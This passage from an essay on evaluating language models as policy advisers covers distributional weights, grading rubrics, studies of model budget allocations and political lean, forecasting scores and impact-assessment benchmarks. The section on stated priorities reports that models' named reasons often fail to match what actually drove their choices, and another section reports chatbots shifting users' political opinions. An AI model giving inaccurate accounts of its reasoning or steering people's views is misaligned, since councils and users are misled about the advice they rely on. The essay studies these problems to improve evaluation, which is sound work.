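| 1.3 | −8.4 | 28.7 | B |
| 1.5 | −14.1 | 31.8 | B |

Compared with B, option A gives the richer group £30 million more and the poorer group £20 million less. A is therefore better only if a pound for a poorer household counts for less than 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 times as much as a pound for a richer one. The richer group has four times the income of the poorer group, so a pound for a poorer household counts for 4^η times as much, and the ranking flips from A to B when η rises above about 0.29.

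HM Treasury calls such a point a switching value. It suggests finding the value at which the preferred option becomes worse than another option, and the value at which its net benefit becomes negative. For option A, these values are 0.29 and 1.

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), which explains how to compare costs and benefits in different years, sets a closely related parameter at 1.0 rather than 1.3, and cites estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5. Option A breaks even at 1.0 and does harm overall at 1.3. But option B does better than A at all three values, so to choose between them the council doesn't need to settle which estimate is best, only whether to give poorer households noticeably more weight.

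With other figures, the exact value can change which option wins. If option A gave the richer group £60 million and cost the poorer group nothing, the flip point would be about 1.16. A would win by 30 to 25 at the value for discounting, and B would win by 28.7 to 24.4 at the value for distribution. A useful memo therefore has to state whether the flip point falls inside the range of values that people seriously defend.

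The question about η is partly factual, since researchers can study how much extra money improves people's lives at different incomes, but whether the council should act on the answer is normative. A councillor could accept 1.3 as a good estimate and still want to choose the project with the largest total gain, leaving help for poorer households to taxes and benefits.

American guidance shows how quickly the official answer can change. The White House budget office's Circular A-4 tells agencies how to compare the costs and benefits of regulations. Agencies had traditionally counted every dollar equally, but in 2023 the office revised the circular to encourage weights based on a formula like the Treasury's. Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the final version kept the draft's recommendations on weighting. President Trump's executive order of 31 January 2025, *Unleashing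 Prosperity Through Deregulation*, directed the office to revoke that version and bring back the one from 2003. Susan Dudley, a former head of the office that reviews regulations, called this "the right thing to do", according to E&E News in *Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*.

A benchmark question about America's official weights would therefore have needed a different answer key in 2024 than in 2022 or 2026. For Britain, the question writer has to specify whether the value is the one used for distribution or for discounting.

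### What a grader can score

The calculation suggests four criteria, none of which requires the grader to prefer roads or buses:

- The memo names the value on which the ranking depends. "Option A offers better value for money" hides it, whereas "option A is better if a pound counts the same for everyone" states it.
- It calculates the result correctly under at least two values. HM Treasury similarly requires analysts to show weighted estimates next to unweighted ones.
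- It finds the flip point and says what it means. "B is better if you count a pound for the poorer group as worth more than £1.50 for the richer group" will help a councillor more than "η = 0.29".
- It says whose choice the value is. The Treasury's guidance leaves the balancing to decision makers, which here means the council.

Each criterion is worth 2 points. A memo that says only "choose B because it is fairer" might earn 1 point for mentioning fairness. A memo that correctly adds £30 million and £20 million, then recommends A, might also earn 1 point, for half of the calculation. A memo that meets all four criteria in full scores 8 whether it recommends A, B or neither.

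The fourth point should depend on the third, because a model can easily add "this is ultimately a matter for the council" to any memo. Unless the memo also gives the flip point, that sentence leaves the decision to the councillors but gives them no information about it.

The evaluator can also state the value in the prompt and vary it. The model should recommend A when told to count every pound equally and B when told to use 1.3. Moving from 1.0 to 1.3 should change the figures but not the recommendation. A model that recommends the buses every time is ignoring the client's instructions, even if many people would like the result. Using new incomes and amounts in each version will keep the model from repeating a calculation it has seen before.

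A memo can also give a flip point for a benefit that has no price. A night bus that costs £6 million more than the benefits analysts can put in pounds, but lets 3,000 care workers get to work, is worthwhile if that access is worth at least £2,000 to each of them. The memo doesn't have to put a value on that access, but HM Treasury asks analysts to say whether the required figure is likely, and a grader can check whether the memo gives evidence for its answer.

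### The weights that models use unasked

Most users will not specify a value for η, so it matters what models do without one. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, told four models that they were public policy experts and had them divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, all of which are now old. Each model produced six budgets per country, for a total of 48 across the four models.

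The models allocated an average of 15.3 per cent of the budget to pensions and older people in Spain and 14.1 per cent in Germany. The share was 40 to 45 per cent in the reference budget, which Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán built from OECD and EU statistics. The models also gave housing about four times its reference share and employment about twice. The researchers conclude that language models reflect public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment are prominent, rather than how governments spend money.

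The comparison exaggerates the gap because the two budgets cover different areas. The researchers' reference shares cover pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing, and add up to roughly 100 per cent. The models also had to fund education, justice, migration, the environment and other areas, which left less for those six. Comparing only the five areas for which the researchers give both figures gives a different result.

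| Area | Models' average | Reference | Models, as a share of the five | Reference, as a share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% | 42.5% | 26% | 49% |
| Health | 18.6% | 27.5% | 31% | 32% |
| Employment | 11.2% | 5.5% | 19% | 6% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 2% | 15% | 2% |
| Family | 5.9% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

The apparent shortfalls in health and family spending almost disappear. Pensions still get only about half their reference share, and the excess for housing and employment grows.

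The prompt may explain some of what remains. It described Spain's housing crisis, its youth unemployment of about 28 per cent, and housing shortages in German cities. It also mentioned ageing in both countries, but not what either government currently spends on pensions. The models may have been responding to the problems in the prompt rather than to public debate in their training data. Giving them the existing budget and asking what they would change would help separate these explanations.

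A model can depart from actual spending without making a mistake, since a government may spend too little on housing, for example. But pensions are commitments to people who have already retired. In the Spanish prompt, reducing pensions from 42.5 per cent of the $390 billion (about $166 billion) to 15.3 per cent (about $60 billion) means a cut of roughly $100 billion. A memo that proposes this without mentioning the cut is a bad one, whatever the writer's views on spending for the young and the old.

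The models also differed from one another. In Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6 per cent of the budget and GPT-4o gave them 7.9. The significance tests for these comparisons appear to overstate the evidence, because the main test statistic cannot exceed 23 for 24 budgets, and the researchers report 49.5 for justice. They seem to have counted every line of a budget as a separate observation, although the lines in one budget depend on each other. The gap on pensions is clear without a test, since all six of Claude's Spanish budgets gave them about 24 to 26 per cent. DeepSeek was much less consistent on health, which received anywhere from 7 to 24 per cent of its Spanish budgets in response to the same prompt, so an evaluator who asked only once could have drawn opposite conclusions about its priorities.

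A model's values can't be inferred from its budget alone, even if the budget is consistent. One model might favour housing because it gives young families more weight than pensioners, while another might give both groups equal weight but expect an extra billion to achieve more in housing. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator has to state what the money would achieve, as in the example with options A and B.

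*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used role play instead of budgets. It tested eight models on twenty scenarios, such as a friend's reaction when their city becomes a sanctuary for migrants. Each scenario has four stages, in which the model gives its first reaction, weighs conflicting loyalties, under a deadline names what is non-negotiable, and explains what it sacrificed. Three language models then judge how strongly each response shows ten traits, such as egalitarianism, deference to authority and individual responsibility. Half the traits count as liberal and half as conservative, and the overall score runs from −100 (right) to 100 (left).

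Seven of the models averaged between about 25 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this was not reliably different from zero. (Khetan and Khetan also give it a score of −22.7 elsewhere in the paper.)

Zero is not neutral on this scale, however. The judges gave a deliberately balanced response an average score of 15.5. They agreed closely on that score, so agreement among judges does not show that the scale is centred. The choice of traits may explain the offset. The traits include moral certainty and nuanced pragmatism, and the even split between liberal and conservative traits implies that one of these counts for each side. Grok, the model furthest to the right, scored unusually high on moral certainty, so nuanced pragmatism probably counts as liberal. If so, a model that weighs a trade-off carefully will score further left as a result.

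The role play did make models commit more firmly to a position. On a scale from 0 to 5, commitment rose from 3.08 for direct political questions to 4.47 in the scenarios. This is unsurprising because the prompt asks what is non-negotiable, and an adviser who set out the choice for the council would have scored lower. PoliticsBench also doesn't measure how much of one value a model would give up for another. We can't tell from a high mark for egalitarianism and a low one for tradition whether the model would accept an extra minute of delay for every driver to spare 50 or 500 care workers the charge.

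### Whether stated priorities match choices

Asking a model what it would give up may not reveal what it does give up, as Freedman and Toni (2026) found in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They had models choose between pairs of options and name the attribute that mattered most to each choice. In the policy version, each option was rated low, medium or high on effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation, and neither option in a pair was better on every attribute. The aim was the best outcome for a community over five years.

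The researchers used each model's choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave to each attribute. They used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here p is the probability that the model chooses option A. Each d is the number of levels by which A beats B on one attribute, negative if B is better. Each β is the weight that best fits the model's past choices, and β₀ accounts for a tendency to choose whichever option is labeled A.

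For example, suppose a model's weights are 1.2 for effectiveness and 0.8 for safety, and β₀ is zero. Option A is one level more effective, B is two levels safer, and they are otherwise equal. Effectiveness contributes 1.2 in favour of A, and safety contributes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 in favour of B. The total is −0.4, so the model should choose A about 40 per cent of the time, even though effectiveness has the larger weight.

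On 100 new problems, the fitted weights predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices. The attribute the models named matched the decisive one under those weights only 61.0 per cent of the time. On the policy problems, the figures were 83.2 and 69.7 per cent. The models were all fairly small and included GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B.

The gap between 80.4 and 61.0 makes the stated reasons look worse than they were. When the weights predict A and the model chooses B, the model will normally name an advantage of B, which can't match the attribute that favours A. If models always named an advantage of the option they chose, the reasons matched in about 76 per cent (61.0 ÷ 80.4) of the cases in which the weights predicted the choice correctly. But an option has at most three advantages, so naming one at random would also match fairly often.

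Freedman and Toni describe the fitted weights as a reconstruction, so the weights don't directly show what happens inside a model either. The reconstruction passed a useful check. When they replaced one attribute of a drug with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of its packaging, the irrelevant attribute came out as decisive in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

An evaluator can use the same method on the congestion charge. The model would assess 100 versions of the proposal that differ in journey times, revenue, and costs to poorer households and shops, then state its priorities. Suppose its stated top priority is fairness to poorer households, but its recommendations change only when journey times do. This mismatch is a fault whatever the right priorities are, because councillors who read the memo will think its advice is based on fairness. The evaluator should publish the estimated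 weights without scoring them, so that a council can see which weights the model is likely to apply if the council doesn't specify its own.

### Scores for several goals

Analysts who have more than one criterion often score each option on each criterion and add up the results:

total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

Suppose option A scores 9 out of 10 for journey times and 3 for fairness, and option B scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, B wins by 6.5 to 6, but A wins if journey times get more than about 56 per cent of the weight. The memo should report that threshold and say what a 0 and a 10 mean, because the weights have no clear meaning otherwise.

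*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, built at Harvard, that applies this method to AI legislation. It scores a bill on five goals, each with its own weighted rubric: national security, safety and security, antitrust, civil and human rights, and industrial policy. In the industrial policy rubric, workforce development counts for 25 per cent and energy for 10. The researchers interviewed 24 experts, who found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers. Carvão and colleagues describe the weights as contested judgements and publish their code so that users can change the weights.

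The tool measures how closely a bill's wording matches each rubric. It splits the bill into overlapping 200-word passages and calculates the cosine similarity between every passage and every rubric line. The highest similarity for each line becomes the bill's score on that line. POLIS-Bench also used cosine similarity for written answers.

Carvão and colleagues compared the tool's scores with those of six commercial language models given the same rubrics. For the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's law on competition among large online platforms, the tool gave 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave 100 and 2.5. The researchers conclude that commercial models "flatten" bills by capturing only the main subject and not secondary provisions.

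The difference may come largely from the tool's scale. Texts about related subjects usually have moderately similar vectors, so scores near 0 or 100 are rare and most fall between 40 and 65. If 40 counted as 0 and 65 as 100, the Digital Markets Act would score about 41 for antitrust and slightly below 0 for industrial policy. This rescaling alone would bring the industrial policy score close to Gemini's.

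The tool gave the AI provisions of an American defence act 49.3 for antitrust, only one point less than it gave the Digital Markets Act, Europe's main competition law. Unless those provisions are almost as concerned with competition as the Digital Markets Act is, a score of 49 can mean very little.

Using the highest score from any passage can also inflate a long bill's score, because the bill has more chances to contain a passage that happens to resemble a rubric line. The tool also does not distinguish a provision that promotes something from one that restricts or exempts it, so "Nothing in this Act affects export controls" would probably score well for export controls.

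Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of measure compresses scores and that the tool's wider spread across goals does not make it superior. They argue that the scores also reflect real overlap between policy goals, which is surely true of some bills. Commercial models may also miss secondary provisions. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, gave the defence act zero for civil and human rights, while GPT-5.2 spread its scores more widely. But the comparison cannot show which scores are right, because it has no set of bills in which people have marked every relevant provision.

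Scoring a bread recipe would show how high the tool scores a text with no policy in it. Adding a paragraph on workforce training to a competition bill would show which systems detect a secondary provision, and whether they raise the industrial policy score without changing the others.

Even with a better scale, the tool would measure which goals a bill discusses rather than how it trades them off. For example, a by-law could devote ten pages each to fairness and traffic but exempt no care workers.

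### Options that no weights can rank

Every method described so far assumes that the options can be ranked once someone has chosen the weights. Wang argues that this misdescribes choices between incommensurable options, which no single scale can represent. Wang's example is a self-driving car that chooses its path by adding up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives reliably, and nobody claims that the weights represent a defensible view of how to share out risk.

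Leaving out the weights doesn't solve the problem. An analyst could instead list every option that no other option beats on all criteria, as the researchers in the liver transplant study did. But Wang points out that such a list doesn't distinguish easy choices from hard ones. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both be on it, because the cake is better in one respect. The list also doesn't distinguish equally good options from incommensurable ones.

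The argument is a good reason not to report a weighted total as the answer. It is a weaker objection to a table of results under different values, which can be reported without claiming that any of the values is correct. A councillor might consider every η from 0.2 to 0.5 reasonable and be unable to choose among them. The table then shows that neither option wins across the whole range, which describes the councillor's difficulty fairly well. For a councillor whose range is 1.0 to 1.5, one option wins throughout, so the choice between A and B is easy.

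The table still cannot represent the view that the harm to a care worker should not be measured in money at all. The memo can describe that harm in words and leave it out of the total, as long as it discloses the omission.

Wang also argues that people can resolve some hard choices by deliberating until they form a preference, whereas current AI agents can only pick arbitrarily. Whether or not that is true, a council only needs the model to recognise hard choices. Language models can say that a choice is hard, and an evaluator can test whether they say so at the right times by mixing three kinds of pairs: those in which one option is better on every criterion, those in which a trivial benefit competes with a serious harm, and those in which two serious interests conflict. A model is evasive if it calls every pair hard and overconfident if it calls none of them hard.

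Slightly improving one option can also test a model's consistency. A model that calls A and B exactly equal should prefer A once the evaluator adds a resurfaced street to A. If it still has no preference, its first answer was wrong by its own standards. A model that originally said the options could not be ranked may reasonably stay undecided.

### Following preferences or judging interests

If a memo leaves the weights to the council or to residents, its writer still has to decide what respecting their choice means. Political theorists distinguish between delegates, who do what the people they represent say they want, and trustees, who do what they themselves judge to be in those people's interests.

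A delegate and a trustee can disagree about the congestion charge. In a survey, most low-income residents might say they want better roads, while travel records show that the average low-income household would save £200 a year under option B and £50 under option A. A delegate would report support for A, while a trustee might recommend B. The distributional weights above are closer to the trustee's approach, because they rely on estimates of how far money improves people's lives rather than on how residents say the council should weigh different groups.

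A delegate may pass on a preference that depends on a mistake, such as the belief that motorcyclists would have to pay, while a trustee may replace people's values with its own. The residents in the survey may know that they would save more under B but plan to buy a car, or care more about their street than about £150. A grader can check how much they would save, but the travel records can't show whether savings are what matters most to them.

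A model acting as a delegate also has influence, because it can change the preferences it then follows. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe two experiments from 2024 by Fisher and colleagues, in which people talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral model. Participants expressed political opinions and divided a budget among four areas of government before and after the conversation. Their opinions and budgets moved towards the model's bias, even when that bias conflicted with their original views. Knowing more about AI reduced the effect but did not remove it. A city that lets residents discuss the charge with a chatbot should therefore record their preferences both before and after the conversation.

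For a benchmark, the evaluator can give the model the survey and the travel records and request three memos. The model is asked to represent what residents want in the first and to judge which option would save them the most money in the second. For the third, it is given neither role. The first memo should report the support for A and correct any factual mistakes behind it. The second should recommend B and mention that most of these residents disagree. The third should tell the council that the survey favors A but B would save residents the most money, because if the model reported only one of these findings, it would be choosing between the two roles without disclosing the choice.

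## Scoring assessments of social impact

Before a proposal is adopted, analysts can use a social impact assessment to examine how it would affect different groups of people. Travel records can show how much an average low-income household would save on bus fares, but not whether a care worker would give up her job because of the congestion charge or an ambulance would arrive sooner. Analysts look for these effects in the assessment. Frank Vanclay's principles for the International Association for Impact Assessment, the field's professional body, cover policies as well as building projects, and unintended effects as well as intended ones.

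### What an assessment contains

The NSW Department of Planning, Housing and Infrastructure's *Social Impact Assessment Guideline* (2021) applies to schools, road tunnels and other large projects in the Australian state of New South Wales, but most of its steps would suit a congestion charge:

- Affected groups. Analysts work out where people would feel the effects instead of drawing an arbitrary boundary, such as 500 metres around a site. They also look for vulnerable people, including those with low incomes, disabilities or insecure housing. An assessment of the charge should therefore cover care workers who live outside the city.
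- Baseline. Analysts describe conditions and trends without the project.
- Direct and indirect effects. There are eight categories, ranging from health and livelihoods to people's say in decisions that affect them. A care worker who pays £5 a day is a direct effect of the charge. If her employer then cannot fill the early shift, the patient who waits longer for breakfast is an indirect one.
- Uncertainty. Analysts show how their predictions would change under different assumptions.
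- Mitigation. Analysts propose ways to reduce the harm, then describe the harm that would remain.

### Predictions and ratings of importance

The department has analysts predict each effect and then rate its significance with and without mitigation. Events can show that a prediction was wrong, but they can't show that a rating was. Suppose a memo predicts that 2,000 care workers will pay the charge on most working days and calls this a "moderate" impact. A survey after the launch might find only 500 such workers, but no survey could show that "severe" would have been the right rating for 2,000.

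The evaluator needs separate scores for the model's estimate of how many people a policy will affect and its judgment of how much the effect matters. "The impact on care workers will be minor" merges the two, since it could mean that few of them will pay, or that many will pay and it doesn't matter much. To prevent this, the prompt should ask for a number for the first and a rating for the second.

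A grader can check whether a rating depends on the evidence, even without an answer key. The evaluator gives the model two versions of the same file, one with 200 affected care workers and one with 2,000. A model that writes "minor" both times should explain why the extra 1,800 people make no difference. Mitigation should also lower the rating, but only if it would work. The NSW Department of Planning, Housing and Infrastructure requires, among other things, that a measure alter the impact, last as long as the impact does, and be within the developer's control. An exemption written into the by-law meets all three conditions. A promise to "encourage" private bus companies to run earlier services should hardly lower the rating, because the council does not control the companies.

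### Scoring predictions against events

For predictions stated as probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives a 70 per cent chance that traffic will fall by at least 10 per cent. The model scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if this happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

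A model cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If the true chance is 70 per cent, a forecast of 70 per cent averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. A forecast of 100 per cent averages 0.30, and one of 50 per cent averages 0.25.

A single forecast is weak evidence of a model's skill, since an overconfident model that gave a probability of 100 per cent would have scored a perfect 0 when traffic fell. The evaluator needs dozens of forecasts and a simple method to compare them with, such as always using the share of earlier charges that reached the target as the forecast probability.

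### New York's toll as a test case

New York began charging vehicles to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street on 5 January 2025. According to MTA's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from the transport authority that runs the toll, 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a fall of 11 per cent. The 70 per cent forecast would therefore have scored 0.09.

That score depends on measuring traffic by the number of vehicles entering the zone. The distance driven inside the zone fell by only 7.1 per cent, and someone who had used "traffic" to mean distance driven would have scored 0.49. The sources also disagree about other effects. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) found that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11 per cent but had little effect on air quality. The MTA reported a much smaller rise in speeds and cited a Cornell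 University study that found a large fall in fine-particle pollution.

| Forecast, with a stated chance of 70% | Source of the answer | Change | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle entries fall by at least 10% | MTA | −11% | 0.09 |
| Distance driven falls by at least 10% | MTA | −7.1% | 0.49 |
| Speeds rise by at least 10% | MTA, weekdays | +4% | 0.49 |
| Speeds rise by at least 10% | Cook and colleagues | +11% | 0.09 |
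| Pollution falls by at least 10% | Cornell study | −22% | 0.09 |
| Pollution falls by at least 10% | Cook and colleagues | Little effect | 0.49 |

The gap on speeds may come partly from the sources' different comparisons. The MTA compared speeds with those of 2024. An earlier version of the economists' study, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, compared New York with other cities to estimate what would have happened without the toll. Bus speeds in the zone had been falling in 2023 and 2024. If other traffic was slowing too, a comparison with 2024 would understate the toll's effect. The earlier version put the rise in speeds at 15 per cent and the revised version put it at 11, so the revision changed the right answer to "will speeds rise by at least 12 per cent?" from yes to no.

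The prediction that shops' sales will rise also needs a different answer key from the prediction that the toll will raise them. The MTA reported that sales tax receipts in the city rose by 6.3 per cent, but they might have risen anyway, and Cook and colleagues found that the toll had little effect on consumer spending.

Agencies can also stop publishing the figures needed to check a forecast. According to a presentation published by the US Transportation Research Board, MTA measured the fall in vehicle entries against counts from October 2023, adjusted for the season. MTA published this comparison for the first year but no longer maintains it, so anyone checking a forecast for 2027 would have to rebuild the baseline. Before collecting forecasts, an evaluator should write down the measure, the baseline, the source and the date.

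New York's first year is no longer a fair forecasting test for recent models, because the results may be in their training data. GPT-6 Astra's reported knowledge cut-off is 30 April 2026, almost four months after the MTA's press release.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Social scientists run experiments far more often than cities introduce tolls, so experiments give evaluators many more outcomes to score. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses to 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real ones and matched or beat human forecasts.

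A high correlation does not show that the predicted effects are the right size. Suppose three policies raise bus use by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9. The correlation is 1, but each prediction is three times the true effect, so a council that relied on the predictions to decide how many buses to buy would buy too many.

Field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life, are closer to policy. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78 per cent accuracy in predicting the results of 276 of them, with lower accuracy on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so some of the accuracy may come from models having seen the results in training.

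Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, reduced this problem by using results that first appeared after each model's cut-off. The models received the researchers' published plans and had no access to the web. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news reports, and excluded papers whose results had already come out. Vivalt also prompted the models to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none from the remaining papers but some from the excluded ones.

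Vivalt scored the forecasts of effect size by squared error, which the Brier score uses for probabilities. Effects were measured in standard deviations, which describe how much people differ from one another. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for always predicting the average effect from the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Astra's median absolute error was 0.053 standard deviations. If the number of bus trips people take each week had a standard deviation of 4, that would be about 0.2 trips.

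Some of the remaining error is not the models' fault, because an experiment with a limited sample gives only an estimate of the true effect. Vivalt corrected for this where possible by subtracting the squared standard error of each result:

adjusted squared error = (forecast − reported effect)² − (standard error of the reported effect)²

After the correction, Astra's average fell to 0.015 and that of the "average effect" method to 0.032, so the model's lead grew.

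The models' estimates of their own uncertainty, which an impact assessment has to report, were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models, they did so between 75 and 83 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.1, the oldest model, the figure was only 65 per cent. Wider ranges generally came with larger errors, so a council could use the width of a range to decide whether a prediction needs a pilot study.

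This is strong evidence that models can predict social effects they have not read about, but weaker evidence that they can predict the effects of a congestion charge. Nearly all the papers used randomised experiments, in which some people get the treatment and others do not, whereas a charge applies to a whole city. Vivalt also started with 14,103 questions and could use only 1,459, mostly because the papers contained no unique numerical result to match the question. The score therefore omits effects that researchers planned to study but did not clearly report.

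### Realistic people, wrong effects

An analyst could have a model simulate the answers of thousands of residents, with and without the charge, and compare them, instead of asking it for the effect directly. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested this approach on a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three small, older models predicted each participant's answers from that person's profile.

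The models' simulated answers were realistic, with an average error only 7 per cent larger than that of two standard regression methods, which had the advantage of being fitted to real answers. But the models' errors in estimating the interventions' effects were 2.1 times as large as the regressions'. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

For example, suppose 20 per cent of residents take the bus at current fares and 24 per cent would take it at lower ones, an effect of 4 percentage points. A simulation that gives 30 and 34 per cent is off by 10 points on both figures but gets the effect right. Another that gives 22 per cent for both is off by only 2 points on each but shows no effect.

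Choosing a prompt because it produces realistic answers can therefore worsen estimates of effects. When Li and Ji added examples from similar respondents, the answers became more realistic, but the estimated effects became less accurate in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. Claude 3 Haiku's error in estimating the effect on people's actions rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points.

The models did worst on actions, partly because they overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. The correlation between belief in climate change and climate-friendly action was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini, and with one prompt it reached 0.75. A simulation of the congestion charge could make the same mistake by predicting that everyone who approves of buses will stop driving. The city should check the simulation against a past fare change with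 a known effect before trusting it.

### Running the proposal in a simulation

In an agent-based model, simulated people follow rules and react to one another, so an analyst can look for effects that no individual intended, such as a traffic jam. *PolicySimEval* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for systems that build and interpret such models. It has 20 full policy scenarios with expert solutions, 65 narrower tasks and 200 automatically generated ones. The best system, GPT-4o with web search, achieved a "coverage rate" of 24.5 per cent on the full scenarios.

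The figure measures word overlap with the expert's text, so it does not mean that the system found about a quarter of the effects, as the name suggests. As with the care-home recommendations, a correct answer in different words would score badly. The benchmark also measures the share of the experts' arguments that the system made, which is closer to what a council would want to know. The same system scored 22.4 per cent on that measure.

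The benchmark's measure of outcomes has a more serious problem for impact assessment, because Kang and colleagues compare each simulated outcome with an "ideal" one, not with anything that happened. If the ideal were a 20 per cent fall in traffic and the real fall were 11 per cent, a simulation that predicted 20 would score higher than one that correctly predicted 11.

Some of the published comparisons may also be backwards. Kang and colleagues define one measure as the average error in the simulated people's behaviour and another as the average time taken, but they describe the systems with the highest figures as the best calibrated and the fastest. Unless they reversed the scales before publishing, those systems were the least accurate and the slowest.

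In *What Would an LLM Do?*, Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) connected a simulation to a policy choice. They wrote one scenario about homelessness with local experts and had GPT-4.1 generate the other 169. Of the 170 scenarios, 40 were set in each of Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend in Indiana, and Macau, and ten had no location. Each scenario offered four policies, and six models chose among them. Two experts from each city except Macau also ranked the policies in 20 scenarios.

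GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, or more often. In Barcelona both figures were 50 per cent. In South Bend the model matched the experts' first choices 50 per cent of the time, while the two experts matched each other only 20 per cent of the time. Random choices among four options would match 25 per cent of the time, more often than the South Bend experts did, so their choices can hardly serve as an answer key. These percentages come from only ten scenarios per city.

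Experts and GPT-4.1 differed more clearly in the kind of policy they chose. Experts often preferred policies that build skills or social ties, while GPT-4.1 leaned towards policies for immediate safety and health. For people living in their cars in South Bend, the expert chose grants to help them move into stable rooms, and the model chose a guarded car park.

Le Coz and colleagues then simulated three Barcelona scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the expert had disagreed. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each policy into changes to the rules that 80 simulated people followed for two months. GPT-4.1's policies did slightly better than the expert's in every scenario on all four needs measured, from physical needs to self-esteem. In one scenario the differences were only 0.001 to 0.003. The significance tests compare each policy with no policy, so they do not show that GPT-4.1's choices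 beat the expert's.

The design may also have favoured GPT-4.1. A guarded car park helps on the first night, but job training may take longer than two months to have an effect. DeepSeek-R1 also set the effects of each policy before the simulation began. If it gave a peer-support scheme little effect on loneliness, the simulated people would stay lonely, and readers could mistake that assumption for a finding.

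An evaluator can test a simulation for built-in assumptions in several ways. One is to simulate a policy that should have no effect on homelessness, such as changing the office's logo. If the simulation finds an effect, it is responding to the fact that there is a policy rather than to what the policy does. Another is to have three different models write the rules and see how much the result changes. The evaluator can also check the simulation against past data. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025), which describes a related project, reports that the number of people sleeping rough in Barcelona rose from 658 in 2008 to 1,063 in 2022. A simulation that starts from the conditions of 2008 should produce a rise of roughly that size before anyone uses it to compare policies.

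Such checks are easiest for events that recur. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) lists transport disruptions and seasonal hospital demand as suitable subjects, and notes that long-term climate adaptation often lacks a stable baseline. Daily traffic is also suitable, since the city can compare simulated counts with real ones before it introduces the charge.

### Comparing with published assessments

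Governments have published thousands of impact assessments, which seem to offer a ready supply of reference answers. *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (Meyur, Phan and colleagues, 2024) used nine American environmental impact statements, which cover social and economic effects as well as environmental ones. Experts chose 90 passages from them, and GPT-4 wrote questions and answers about each passage. After checks, 1,590 questions remained in the benchmark, NEPAQuAD. Half of them have yes-or-no answers. For the others, GPT-4's judgment of factual correctness counts for 75 per cent of the score and similarity to the reference answer for 25 per cent.

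Five models, all now old, answered with different amounts of help.

| What the model received | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| The question only | 63–67% |
| The full document | 60–66% |
| Three passages found by a search program | 73–75% |
| The passage behind the question | 73–81% |

The models scored about as well without the document as with all of it, partly because some could process only the beginning of the longest documents. The high scores without it also show that a model can get much of the test right through general knowledge and guessing.

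Some of the questions about social effects have no established correct answer. One passage describes upgrades to the heating and power plant at Fort Wainwright, an army base in Alaska, and calls the surrounding borough a commercial centre and a hub for remote villages. A question asks what cultural or commercial impacts might arise from the upgrades, "considering its status as a regional hub". The reference answer suggests new businesses and changes to the area's social dynamics, but nobody observed these effects and the passage does not predict them. GPT-4 also seems to have confused the base with the borough. A model that answered that a boiler upgrade would probably have very few such impacts would score badly, although it might well be right.

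NEPAQuAD mainly tests whether a model can read an assessment. To test whether it can write one, an evaluator could supply the project description and the baseline, withhold the chapter on impacts, and compare the model's list of affected groups with the published one.

The published list may be incomplete. Suppose the city's assessment of the congestion charge names eight groups, all of them residents, because the analysts surveyed only households within the city limits. One memo names all eight and scores 1. Another names seven of them, plus care workers who commute from outside the city, and scores 0.875. If graders confirm the addition using shift records and add it to the list, both memos score 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89. As with competing positions, graders should check additions before rejecting them, and report validity next to coverage.

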